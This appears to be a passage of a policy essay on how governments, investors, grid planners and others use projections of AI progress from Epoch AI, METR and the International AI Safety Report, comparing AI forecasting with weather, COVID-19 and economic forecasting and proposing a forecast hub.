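Lists of paying clients give the clearest evidence of who uses projections. Epoch AI consulted for the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology in 2024–25 and for the EU's AI Office in 2026. It wrote a report on the energy demand of AI training with EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry. The investment firm Bridgewater paid for consultations, and Sequoia's Global Equities arm paid for research on how reinforcement learning scales, which outsiders find very expensive to study for themselves. METR gets a small part of its income from a contract to advise the AI Office on methods for assessing the risk of losing control of AI systems.

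Unlike readers of published projections, clients can choose the question and ask for more detail. Epoch prefers partners who make important decisions about AI, especially governments. It prioritises work it can publish, but makes exceptions, such as for advice to governments on sensitive topics. It also aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants, so that its donors don't subsidise its clients. This policy is sensible for a charity, but it makes tailored advice too expensive for many poorer governments.

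### How many models will a threshold cover?

The EU's AI Act uses a threshold of 10^25 FLOP to identify models that may pose "systemic risks". A regulator with a rule like this needs to know how many models will exceed the threshold, because each one means more documents to read and perhaps more tests to run.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) uses a higher threshold, 10^26 FLOP, and projects that 235 notable models will pass it by 2030 if trends continue. Its conservative scenario gives 61 and its aggressive one 528. Epoch first estimated the size of each year's largest training run from investment, chip prices and the length of runs. It then assumed that the training compute of other models, relative to the largest, would be distributed roughly as it had been since 2010. Epoch thanks an official at the UK science department for support and input throughout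 the project, although this doesn't show that the department paid for it. Epoch knew of only one other detailed forecast of this kind, and that forecast's main data also came from Epoch.

A simpler model makes it easier to see how an error in the growth rate affects the count. Suppose the largest run of 2025 used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, close to Epoch's estimate for xAI's Grok-3. Suppose also that developers release ten models a year in each tenfold range of compute below the largest run. The number of new models above a threshold T is then:

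new models per year = 10 × log10(largest run / T)

The table compares fivefold growth in the largest run each year, which is close to the recent trend, with twofold growth.

| Year | Above 10^26, fivefold growth | Above 10^26, twofold growth | Above 10^27, fivefold growth | Above 10^27, twofold growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| 2026 | 14 | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| 2027 | 21 | 13 | 11 | 3 |
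| 2028 | 28 | 16 | 18 | 6 |
| 2029 | 35 | 19 | 25 | 9 |
| Total | 105 | 65 | 58 | 18 |

If one official can review four models a year, the regulator will need nine officials in 2029 under fivefold growth and five under twofold growth. A regulator that planned for twofold growth and got fivefold growth would be unable to review about 15 of that year's 35 models.

This error is smaller than one might expect. By 2029, the largest run is 39 times bigger under fivefold growth than under twofold growth, but the total number of models above 10^26 is only 1.6 times higher. Once the largest runs are far above the threshold, making them ten times larger adds only ten models a year.

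Raising the threshold to 10^27 reduces the workload but makes the growth rate matter more. The two totals are then 58 and 18, more than a threefold difference. Epoch's scenarios also diverge more at higher thresholds. A regulator that keeps raising its threshold to cover only the largest models will therefore need better forecasts than one with a fixed threshold.

Other assumptions can matter more than growth. Doubling the number of models in each tenfold range doubles every figure in the table. Epoch counts a base model and the versions that developers build on it as one model. If three versions of each model counted separately under the law, the 105 models would become 315.

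Even the number of models that have already passed the EU's threshold is uncertain. In 2025, Epoch AI listed 33 that it thought had passed it, and another 22 that it could not confidently rule out. It rated only nine of the 33 estimates as high-precision and called ten speculative. When Epoch tested its method of inferring compute from benchmark scores, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Jared Kaplan has said that most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than 10^26 FLOP. If other companies are similar, Epoch's median projection of about 30 notable models above that line by the start of 2027 will turn out too high.

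A regulator can require developers to report the compute of models they have already trained, but it still needs a projection to decide how many people to hire for 2029.

### Electricity and investment

Grid planners must decide even earlier, because power stations and transmission lines take years to build. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of research for policymakers, projects that the largest training runs of 2030 will need between 4 and 16 gigawatts. The difference is about the output of a dozen large nuclear reactors. Estimates of worldwide demand vary even more. Epoch expected AI data centres to need around 100 gigawatts of capacity by 2030, and cited forecasts collected by the research organisation RAND that ranged from 45 to 327.

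Planners also can't tell from a national or global total where companies will build. One new data centre can overwhelm a local grid even if the country has plenty of power overall, so planners need companies' construction plans as well as a trend line.

America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* argues that a small office tracking scaling laws could have foreseen AI's energy bottleneck years earlier. Such an office would certainly have been cheap, but by 2024 Epoch had published an analysis of whether power supplies could keep up with AI. For at least part of that time, then, the government may have lacked people to read and act on forecasts rather than people to make them.

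Projections for regulators and grid planners also depend on each other. An early version of Epoch's model counts implied electricity demand for 2030 that looked too high, so Epoch cut the assumed cost of the largest computing cluster from about $300 billion to $200 billion. If utilities build faster than Epoch expected, more models could cross the regulators' threshold.

Both projections depend on investors continuing to pay. The Indian Express reports that Wall Street investors study METR's time-horizon chart for signs that the boom is speeding up or tapering off, and suggests that it may be only a slight exaggeration to say the chart is holding up the global stock market. The exaggeration is probably more than slight, since investors also look at revenue and chip orders. But Epoch's median scenario requires spending on the largest cluster to grow about threefold a year, and investors who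 find such a projection convincing help supply the money that makes it come true. If they lose confidence, the projections for regulators and grid planners will fail at the same time.

### How the *International AI Safety Report* reaches governments

Many governments that can't afford their own forecasts contribute to the *International AI Safety Report* and receive its findings. The UK government commissioned the report, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, and the UK's AI Security Institute runs its secretariat with Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. More than 30 countries and international organisations, including Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda and the Philippines, nominated members of its advisory panel. The UK government expects these members to share and promote the findings in their own countries, according to its notice about the panel.

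Governments also pass on the International AI Safety Report. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2026* summarises the findings and names Australia's panel member. In a foreword to the report, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw writes that it should help policymakers and others to shape national strategies. The foreword isn't evidence that any ministry has changed a plan because of the report.

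The panel gave only technical feedback, and a separate team did the writing. Nearly all the writers who list an institution work in Europe or North America, and the main exception works for Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation. The senior advisers are somewhat more geographically diverse, and include members at universities in Brazil, Chile and China.

The data come from an even smaller group. Of the 89 new sources in the chapter on AI capabilities by 2030, 20 are by Epoch AI or its researchers, and one of the chapter's writers, Anson Ho, works at Epoch. The chapter's trend in task length comes from METR, and its expert forecasts come from the Forecasting Research Institute. A civil servant in Nairobi who reads the chapter therefore relies on much the same measurements as an investor who reads METR's and Epoch's websites. The civil servant also benefits from the chapter's review by many experts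 and from learning where they disagree.

The chapter also includes four scenarios for 2030 from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. In the slowest, progress stalls, and AI quickly does tasks that take people hours but makes too many mistakes to work without a lot of help. In the fastest, AI matches or surpasses people at mental work and can do the job of a remote worker. Bengio and colleagues treat all four as plausible, which fairly reflects the uncertainty but gives a finance minister little help in setting a budget.

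When many governments rely on the same document, they also share its mistakes. The chapter's summary says that the compute used for the largest models could grow 125-fold by 2030, while the main text says that the current trend would give growth of roughly 3,000-fold. At fivefold growth a year, 125-fold takes three years and 3,000-fold takes five. A ministry's projection could therefore differ by a factor of 24 depending on which figure its staff used.

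Another forecast in the chapter concerns scores on FrontierMath, and Epoch later corrected or removed 42% of that benchmark's problems.

An annual document can also go out of date quickly. The chapter uses a seven-month doubling time for task length, which implies 3.3-fold growth in a year. By November, METR's estimate was about 3.6 months, which implies tenfold growth. Philip Fox, one of the Safety Report's core writers, argues in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, an explainer for policymakers, that an official with time to follow only one indicator should probably choose METR's chart. He rightly tells policymakers to watch the slope rather than the latest score, but the slope has changed too. Writing when the longest horizon was 12 hours, Fox projected that AI would be able to do week-long tasks in 2028 and year-long ones in 2031. Extending METR's November figures gives early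 2027 for a 40-hour week and autumn 2028 for a 2,000-hour year.

### Workers, teachers and campaigners

Projections can affect workers who have never read them. The Indian Express reports that chief executives have radically changed strategy because AI might one day replace entire departments. METR's chart doesn't show whether AI will do so, because it doesn't measure how many jobs AI can do. Bengio and colleagues note that projections for fields other than software engineering are scarce, so nurses and accountants have much less information than programmers about how their own work will change.

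Teachers have a similar problem. A college that starts a three-year course in 2027 will produce its first graduates in 2030, the year covered by the OECD's four scenarios. It could look for skills that would be useful in all of them. The UK's Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* comes closer to what the college needs, because it also covers whether AI will complement or replace human labour and how widely people will adopt it. Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026) describes these scenarios as a tool for making policy more robust, and a college or a trade union could use them the same way.

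Campaign groups and think tanks use the same data in their arguments. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, combines trends in compute and algorithms to estimate that effective capability grows 12- to 15-fold a year. It also cites METR's time horizons. The AI Futures Project considers METR's trend, despite its flaws, the best single piece of evidence for forecasting when AI will automate coding.

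The think tank's range is probably too narrow. Bengio and colleagues estimate that compute grows about fivefold a year and efficiency two- to sixfold, for combined growth of 10- to 30-fold a year. Over four years, the think tank's range compounds to 21,000- to 51,000-fold, while the wider range compounds to 10,000- to 810,000-fold. A reader who saw only the think tank's range would greatly overestimate how much forecasters know.

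### What would a country's own forecasters add?

Britain shows how a government can benefit from measuring AI progress itself. Its AI Security Institute uses its own tests to estimate the length of cybersecurity tasks that AI can complete. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026), the institute estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every eight months. By February it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, at an 80% success rate. METR's figure for software tasks over a similar period was 4.2 months.

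That agreement is useful evidence because the two groups used different tasks. The groups aren't completely separate, since the institute is one of METR's partners and funders. Like METR, the institute is also short of hard tests. Two models released in 2026 succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks in its set, so it couldn't tell whether they had started a new, faster trend.

The revision also shows that readers elsewhere can easily miss a correction. In December 2025, the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* offered the institute's findings, including the eight-month figure, to decision makers "in the UK and across the world". Anyone who kept using that figure would expect task length to grow a little less than threefold in a year, but the February estimate implied almost sixfold growth.

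Governments without a testing institute have more to gain from studying questions that METR and the British institute don't ask. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which AI models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday life in the United States but only 12% of those about Ethiopia. Ethiopian officials who want to use AI in clinics or schools need to know how quickly models are improving on questions about Ethiopia, and they can't learn that from a forecast of how well AI will do American programming tasks.

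Testing models in Amharic would not take much compute. Suppose local experts wrote and checked 1,000 questions, spending 20 minutes on each. At $20 an hour, their work would cost about $6,700. If each answer took 1,000 tokens and a million tokens cost $50, testing six models would cost $300. If the experts kept the questions private and repeated the test every year, they could plot a trend line.

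AI's effect on jobs also depends on local conditions. In some countries more than half the population uses AI, while Bengio and colleagues think the share is below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Low use at home doesn't necessarily protect workers. A local forecaster would know to consider the many people in the Philippines who work in call centres for foreign companies, and whose jobs may depend more on how fast American firms adopt AI than on how fast Filipino firms do.

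For general measurements of AI progress, the case for relying on a few shared sources is much stronger. Timing people on 50 new 32-hour tasks could cost over $1 million, so 30 countries doing it separately would spend more than $30 million to estimate almost the same thing. If each team's estimate had an independent error of about 20%, adding a second team would reduce the error of the average to 14% for another $1 million, and adding 28 more would reduce it to about 4% for another $28 million. The gain would be smaller if the teams copied METR's method, because averaging their results wouldn't remove any bias they shared.

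Shared work also lets small countries benefit from expertise they would struggle to hire. RAND Europe's *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* finds that awareness of the most advanced AI is uneven across European governments, and proposes a single, authoritative report on preparing for artificial general intelligence, led by someone with exceptional political authority and technical credibility. A single report would probably get more attention than 27 national ones, but governments would still need staff who could notice when its numbers were inconsistent or out of date.

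Even Britain, which has a testing institute and its own scenarios, may need more people to forecast AI progress. *UK urged to broaden AI strategy beyond scaling race* (Think Digital Partners, 2026) describes a report in which CETaS, a security research centre at the Alan Turing Institute, recommends a permanent AI assessment function with staff from several disciplines. CETaS also wants the government to monitor 15 alternative approaches to building AI, some of which could make today's scaling curves a poor guide to future progress.

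A poorer country could start with two or three analysts. They could check a shared projection on a laptop, as ErnestScribbler did with METR's published data, and spend the rest of their time on local languages and jobs. They would still depend on METR and Epoch to release enough data for these checks. A government that helps fund a shared source should therefore require it to publish that data.

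## Do comparisons with weather, epidemic and economic forecasting hold?

In weather forecasting, each country contributes its measurements, a few large centres turn them into forecasts, and every country receives the results. For epidemics and the economy, outsiders can make respectable forecasts from data that governments collect. If AI forecasting could copy any of these arrangements, researchers without large budgets would depend much less on AI companies.

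| Field | Who observes | Who computes | Who gets the results | How forecasts are scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | National weather services and satellite agencies | A few large centres, and now smaller groups with AI models | All countries | Against measured weather, every day |
| COVID-19 in the US | Hospitals and health departments | Dozens of research teams | The public, every week | Against reported deaths and cases |
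| The economy | National statistical offices | Banks, universities and central banks | The public, sometimes after a delay | Against official statistics, which later change |
| AI progress | AI companies and a few nonprofits | The same groups, and anyone with a laptop | The public, for released models | Seldom, outside tournaments |

### How weather forecasters share the work

The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) is a UN agency with 193 member states and territories. Under its data policy (WMO, 2021), members "shall" share core data, the measurements that forecasts everywhere need, freely and without restriction. They "should" also share other useful data and may attach conditions, but public researchers and teachers get these data free for non-commercial work. Governments can still decide how much to release. The main pressure on them to share is reciprocity, since a country that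 shares nothing weakens the exchange it relies on.

The measurements go into computer models of the atmosphere, and WMO says all its members receive the output and base their own services on it. Few countries could afford to produce it alone. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which 35 countries support, has a supercomputer with over a million processor cores. ECMWF's *Supercomputer facility* puts the contract at more than €80 million, roughly half the cost of the chip time for one 10^26 FLOP training run. The machine does about 3 × 10^16 operations a second, according to ECMWF's *Fact sheet*, or about 10^24 in a year. This is a hundredth of the operations in such a training run, although weather models need more precise arithmetic, which is slower.

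AI has made the last step much cheaper. Google DeepMind's GraphCast learned to predict weather from ERA5, ECMWF's public reconstruction of past global weather. DeepMind trained it for about four weeks on 32 of Google's chips. Based on the chips' peak speed, that is equivalent to about 6,000 H100-hours and would cost about $15,000. One UK Gateway award would cover this. The trained model can make a ten-day forecast on a single chip in under a minute.

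But DeepMind didn't have to create ERA5, which combines decades of observations with a physics-based model. In July 2025, ECMWF (2025) introduced an AI system that makes 51 forecasts at a time, over ten times faster than its physics-based system and with about a thousandth of the energy. Each new forecast has to start from an up-to-date picture of the atmosphere, and ECMWF still uses physics-based methods to produce that picture from the latest observations.

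In October 2025, ECMWF opened its whole real-time forecast catalogue for anyone to reuse and put a free version online at a resolution of 25 km (ECMWF, 2025). The data in the full catalogue is also free, but users may have to pay for its delivery.

Forecasters also agree on how to keep score. A common measure is the continuous ranked probability score:

CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1[z ≥ y])² dz

For a rainfall forecast, for example, F(z) is the forecast probability that rainfall will be z or less, and y is the rainfall that occurred. The term 1[z ≥ y] equals one when z is at least y and zero otherwise. Lower scores are better. If a forecaster gives one number with no uncertainty, the score is the size of the error. Forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probabilities they believe, so they gain nothing by exaggerating their confidence.

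### Has cheap computing widened who can forecast?

The most impressive example comes from India, where a 2025 project led by the agriculture ministry sent about 38 million farmers AI-based forecasts of when the monsoon rains would start in their area. *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* (Masiwal, Aitken and colleagues, 2026) describes the tests that guided the choice of models. The researchers compared the models' forecasts with Indian rain-gauge records, and ran the openly available models on the years 1965 to 1978, which were not in their training data. For forecasts up to 15 days ahead in India's main monsoon zone, most models' errors were about two days smaller than those of a forecast based on the usual start date. The two models the project chose also predicted an unusual pause in the 2025 monsoon, which lasted almost three weeks.

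The project brought forecasts to many more people, but it did less to widen the group that makes them. One of the chosen models came from ECMWF and the other from Google, and most of the study's researchers worked at American universities. Some AI models also take a lot of computing to run. GenCast, another Google DeepMind model, needed about 100 times as much as the others, so Masiwal and colleagues tested it on fewer years and the project didn't use it.

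India has rainfall records going back to 1901, but Africa's are much thinner. *Suitable Measures for the Potential Operational Utility of AI NWP Rainfall Forecasts* (Nath, Sow and colleagues, 2026) compared three of DeepMind's models with ECMWF's physics-based model over Africa. After statistical correction, the AI models' forecasts were typically about 5% better, but the results varied with the rainfall dataset used for scoring. In dry areas, every model scored worse than a forecast based on past averages when judged against one of the three datasets, perhaps because that dataset is flawed. Google's charitable arm funded the study but had no role in its design or analysis.

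Nath and colleagues conclude that computing power and observations are complements, so having more of one doesn't remove the need for the other. Observations are very scarce in the least developed countries and small island states, where only 9% of the required surface stations report to the international standard, according to the *Annual Programme Narrative Progress Report* (2026) of SOFF, a UN fund that pays for weather stations. ECMWF's experiments suggest that filling such gaps could cut forecast errors in Africa by more than 30%. Sharing basic observations has been mandatory for all countries since 2023, according to Repnik, the fund's director, but the rule does little to help weather services that can't afford the equipment. An analysis cited by WMO (2021) estimates that closing the gap would bring at least $26 in benefits for every dollar spent.

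In Malawi, improving weather observations costs far more than the AI forecasting work. MET Norway's *Successful completion of the AI for EW4All Pilot Project in Malawi* (2025) describes how Malawi's weather service worked with ECMWF and the Norwegian weather service in 2025 to adapt an AI model to the country. Mtilatila's slides, *AI for EW4All in Malawi*, list the Norwegian service's cloud as one place where the model ran. WMO's *CREWS Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Early Warnings for All (EW4ALL) Malawi Project* (2026) gives a budget of 245,000 Swiss francs for the AI work. WMO's *Key Takeaways from the Learning Session* (2026) puts the cost of repairing four surface stations and installing the country's first upper-air station in 15 years at $3.8 million, over ten times as much. In July 2026, Malawi was still testing the AI forecasts alongside conventional ones.

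Small groups can now do some of this work too. *Closing Africa's Early Warning Gap* (2026) describes a free warning service for South Africans that uses Nvidia's released models and public American weather data. Cheap computing has let more people run, test and adapt forecasts, but they still rely on others to build most of the models and take the measurements. Outsiders who study AI are in a similar position. They can fit a curve to published scores for almost nothing, but timing people on very long tasks costs millions.

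### What weather forecasters have that AI forecasters lack

A country can measure the air above it without anyone's permission, but much of what AI forecasters want to measure is private. A weather service also loses less by sharing data than an AI company does, since a temperature reading from Malawi improves other countries' forecasts without giving a competitor any advantage.

Weather forecasters also find out quickly whether they were right. But they share a problem with people who test language models, because as developers train weather models on more recent data, fewer past years remain for a fair test. Nath and colleagues suggest a shift towards scoring forecasts in real time, which is easy with new weather every day but harder for AI, where important models come out much less often.

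Suppose one forecaster's errors are on average 5% smaller than another's, and the gap between their errors typically varies from forecast to forecast by half the average error. Telling them apart with reasonable confidence takes about 400 independent results. Daily forecasts would produce these in just over a year, but forecasts of six AI models a year would take 67 years. If one forecaster's errors were 30% smaller, 11 results would be enough, or about two years of AI models. Scoring can therefore identify forecasters of AI who are much better than others, but not those who are only slightly better.

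The laws of physics also constrain the weather. No comparable law determines how fast AI must improve, and a scaling curve is only a pattern that has held so far. Even GraphCast, which nobody programmed with the equations of physics, can learn from old weather data because air obeys the same laws today as it did in 1979. AI developers change their methods, so data from before they relied heavily on reinforcement learning may be a poor guide to later progress.

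### The COVID-19 Forecast Hub

Epidemics don't follow a fixed curve either, since the spread of a disease depends on what people do. The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub is probably the best example of a system that gave small teams a real part in forecasting. Researchers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst started it in April 2020 and worked with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. More than 90 groups contributed, including universities and companies. Youyang Gu, a data scientist working alone, also submitted widely followed forecasts, which he couldn't have done under an affiliation rule like the UK Gateway's.

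Hospitals and local health departments supplied the underlying figures, and Johns Hopkins University compiled the death counts that the Hub used for scoring. Each week, teams predicted deaths over the next few weeks for the country and each state. A full forecast of deaths consisted of 23 numbers. The team gave the true total a 1% chance of falling below the lowest number, a 50% chance of falling below the middle one, and a 99% chance of falling below the highest.

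Because every team used this format, the Hub could combine the forecasts automatically. For most of the period, it took the median of the teams' values at each of the 23 points. The CDC published the results, and the Hub kept every submission in a public archive.

The Hub's main score rewards narrow ranges but penalises results that fall outside them. For an 80% range, the penalty is ten times the distance by which the range misses:

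score = width of the range + 10 × distance outside it

Suppose one team predicts 900 to 1,100 deaths and another predicts 800 to 1,300. If 1,000 people die, the first team scores 200 and the second scores 500, and lower scores are better. If 1,200 die, the first team scores 1,200 and the second still scores 500. The weighted interval score averages scores like these over several ranges, together with the error of the median. It closely approximates the CRPS.

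*Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality in the United States* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) scored forecasts made from April 2020 to October 2021. The combined forecast was the most consistently accurate. Only two thirds of the 27 individual models with regular submissions beat a simple baseline that held deaths at their recent level. Errors were three to five times larger 20 weeks ahead than one week ahead.

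The Hub did less well on cases. In *Challenges of COVID-19 case forecasting in the US* (2024), Lopez, Cramer and colleagues examined about 9.7 million case forecasts from 24 teams. When cases were rising fast in the largest waves, fewer than half of the actual case counts fell inside ranges that should have contained 95% of them. Combining the forecasts couldn't help much, because almost all the teams missed the same turning points. The turning point that AI forecasters most need to predict is a change in the speed of AI research.

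The Hub also had far more results to score than AI forecasters do, with figures from 50 states every week. Those figures were imperfect because reported cases depended on how many people got tested, much as a model's score depends on who tests it and how. But state death counts were public, and no company had to approve their release.

### What economists do about private data

Economists have more experience with private data, because most economic activity takes place inside companies. National statistical offices can legally require companies to answer surveys. The offices keep each company's answers confidential and publish totals that anyone can use.

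This would be harder to copy for AI. Suppose a statistical office collected training compute figures from the leading developers and published the total. If there were only two developers, each could subtract its own figure to find the other's, which isn't possible when a total covers thousands of companies. Statistical offices often withhold such totals for this reason. The office could publish wide ranges, or wait several months before publishing, and forecasters would still learn more than they know now.

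Economic forecasting needs little compute. The Survey of Professional Forecasters has collected a panel's forecasts of US growth, prices and unemployment every quarter since 1968. The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, which now runs it, publishes the median forecast and each panellist's forecasts under an ID number, so anyone can calculate a panellist's accuracy without knowing their name. An AI company's employees might be more willing to publish forecasts under a similar arrangement, though their forecasts wouldn't count as independent.

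Revisions complicate scoring the panel. The first estimate of US economic growth comes out about a month after a quarter ends, and statisticians may revise it for years. The Philadelphia bank also archives the figures as they stood at each date, so that nobody judges a forecaster for not knowing a later correction. AI forecasters need a similar archive because METR and Epoch AI have also revised published results, and a revision might change how accurate a forecast looks.

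Central banks are the closest parallel to AI companies because they have information that other forecasters lack. Christina and David Romer (2000), in *Federal Reserve Information and the Behavior of Interest Rates*, compared commercial inflation forecasts with the internal forecasts of the US central bank, the Federal Reserve (the Fed). Someone with access to both would have done best to ignore the commercial ones, though later research found that the Fed's lead had shrunk. The Romers suggested that the Fed forecast better mainly because it put more resources into forecasting. AI companies' advantage comes more from data that nobody else has, so an outsider can't overcome it by working harder.

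The Federal Reserve releases its internal forecasts after about five years, and researchers can then score them. That delay would be far too long in AI, because at METR's current doubling time, the time horizon would double almost 17 times before outsiders saw the forecast.

Economists also share some weaknesses with AI forecasters. They often miss turning points, and Prakash Loungani of the International Monetary Fund found that private forecasters predicted only two of 60 recessions in the 1990s a year ahead. The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that patterns in past data can break down when a government changes its policy, because people change their behaviour in response. A scaling curve can fail for a similar reason when developers change how they train models.

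### AI capability has no agreed unit

Economists at least agree on how to calculate economic output, even though the rules are partly a matter of convention. Forecasters of AI don't have an agreed unit of capability. To measure speed, they need an interval scale, meaning one on which every step represents the same amount. Temperature has one, since the rise from 10°C to 20°C is as large as the rise from 20°C to 30°C. Without such a scale, the same results can show progress slowing down, holding steady or speeding up. Suppose four models come out a year apart:

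| Model | Test score | Ability, by the formula behind capability indexes | Odds of a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0 | 1 to 1 |
| B | 73% | 1 | 2.7 to 1 |
| C | 88% | 2 | 7.4 to 1 |
| D | 95% | 3 | 20 to 1 |

The test scores rise by 23 points, then 15, then 7, so progress seems to slow. Ability rises by one unit each year, and the odds rise by more each year. All three columns are correct and put the models in the same order. An index shows steady progress here only because its makers assumed a particular S-shaped curve. Another curve could fit real scores about as well but change the size of the steps.

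Time horizons may not avoid this problem, even though an hour is always the same length. They measure how long tasks take people, and ability may not rise in proportion to that time. METR estimated a horizon of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for its successor, Opus 4.6. If capability were proportional to the horizon, that one update would have added more capability than all the AI research before it, which is hard to believe. Perhaps each small increase in difficulty multiplies the time a person needs, so steady gains in ability produce exponential growth in the horizon.

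One argument for taking the hours at face value is that employers pay for work by the hour, so a model that can do tasks twice as long may be worth about twice as much. That argument is about economic value, though, and a model that can finish an eight-hour programming task can't necessarily do a day's work.

The tests also change as models do, because designers write new ones to distinguish the best current models. Both Epoch's index and METR's horizons show progress speeding up in 2024. Around that time, developers began training models to reason step by step, and many new benchmarks tested maths, coding and reasoning. METR's test was also moving from very short tasks to longer ones, where small gains in reliability matter more. The change in tests could explain part of the acceleration in both measures. Nobody has shown that it does, but the possibility makes their agreement weaker evidence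 that progress really sped up.

Measuring temperature posed similar problems at first. Mercury and alcohol thermometers that agreed at the freezing and boiling points of water could still disagree in between, and physicists needed a theory of heat to settle on a scale. Researchers measuring AI capabilities have neither a theory like that nor fixed points like those of water.

Forecasters can avoid much of this difficulty by predicting specific events. For example, they can predict whether METR will publish a horizon above 200 hours by the end of 2027, which will have a clear answer whatever an hour of horizon means. Forecasts of AI companies' revenue, or of the number of security flaws that AI finds, are also easy to check. None of these measures general capability, but each may be closer to what a particular government or employer needs to know.

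### Forecasts that change what they predict

A rain forecast does not affect the rain, but people can respond to an alarming epidemic forecast by staying at home, which then makes the forecast look too high. A handful of AI companies can likewise respond to a forecast about themselves. They might slow down because the forecast worries them or their regulators, or speed up to stay ahead of a competitor.

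Suppose a company's capability index would rise by 20 points next year if the company ignored forecasts. For each point a published forecast is above 14, the company slows down enough to lose half a point. A forecast of 20 then leads to a rise of 17, but a forecast of 18 is exactly right. If the company speeds up by the same amount instead, a forecast of 20 leads to a rise of 23, and the correct forecast is 26.

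The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed in 1954 that a public forecast can come true even when people react to it, provided their reactions are not too abrupt. But the forecaster has to know how people will react. Individual surprises may average out in an economy with millions of people, whereas one chief executive's decision can change the trend in AI.

Epidemiologists partly solved this problem by separating short-term forecasts from longer-term scenarios. A sister project of the Forecast Hub, the COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, asked teams what would happen over several months under stated assumptions about, for example, vaccination. Forecasters of AI could do the same by giving one projection in which training runs keep growing and another in which an agreement limits them. Scorers could then set aside the projections whose assumptions turned out false.

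### What AI forecasters could copy

A forecast hub for AI would be cheap to set up because it needs almost no computing power. Every quarter, teams could submit 23 numbers for each of several measurements, such as the top score on Epoch's index and the longest time horizon METR has published, forecasting three, six and twelve months ahead. AI forecasting tournaments already collect probabilities, but a hub would ask the same questions every quarter, so people could see which methods work and how quickly accuracy falls as forecasts reach further ahead.

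The Hub's simple baseline is worth copying. An AI version could extend the past year's trend in a straight line, using a logarithmic scale for time horizons. Anyone claiming a better method would have to beat it. An AI hub should also score time horizons in doublings instead of hours. If the true figure is 270 hours, forecasts of 135 and 540 hours would then be equally wrong, whereas scoring in hours would make the higher forecast's error twice as large.

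Covering many benchmarks would give the hub more results to score, as covering the 50 states did for COVID-19. But scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together, so 50 benchmarks would provide far fewer than 50 independent tests of a forecaster.

An AI hub would also need regular, consistent measurements, which the COVID-19 hub got from hospitals and health departments. METR and Epoch could stop publishing a series, or change the tasks behind it, before its forecasts came due. The organisers would therefore have to agree with them in advance to keep at least one older version of each test running, save every set of results with its date, and pay for the extra runs.
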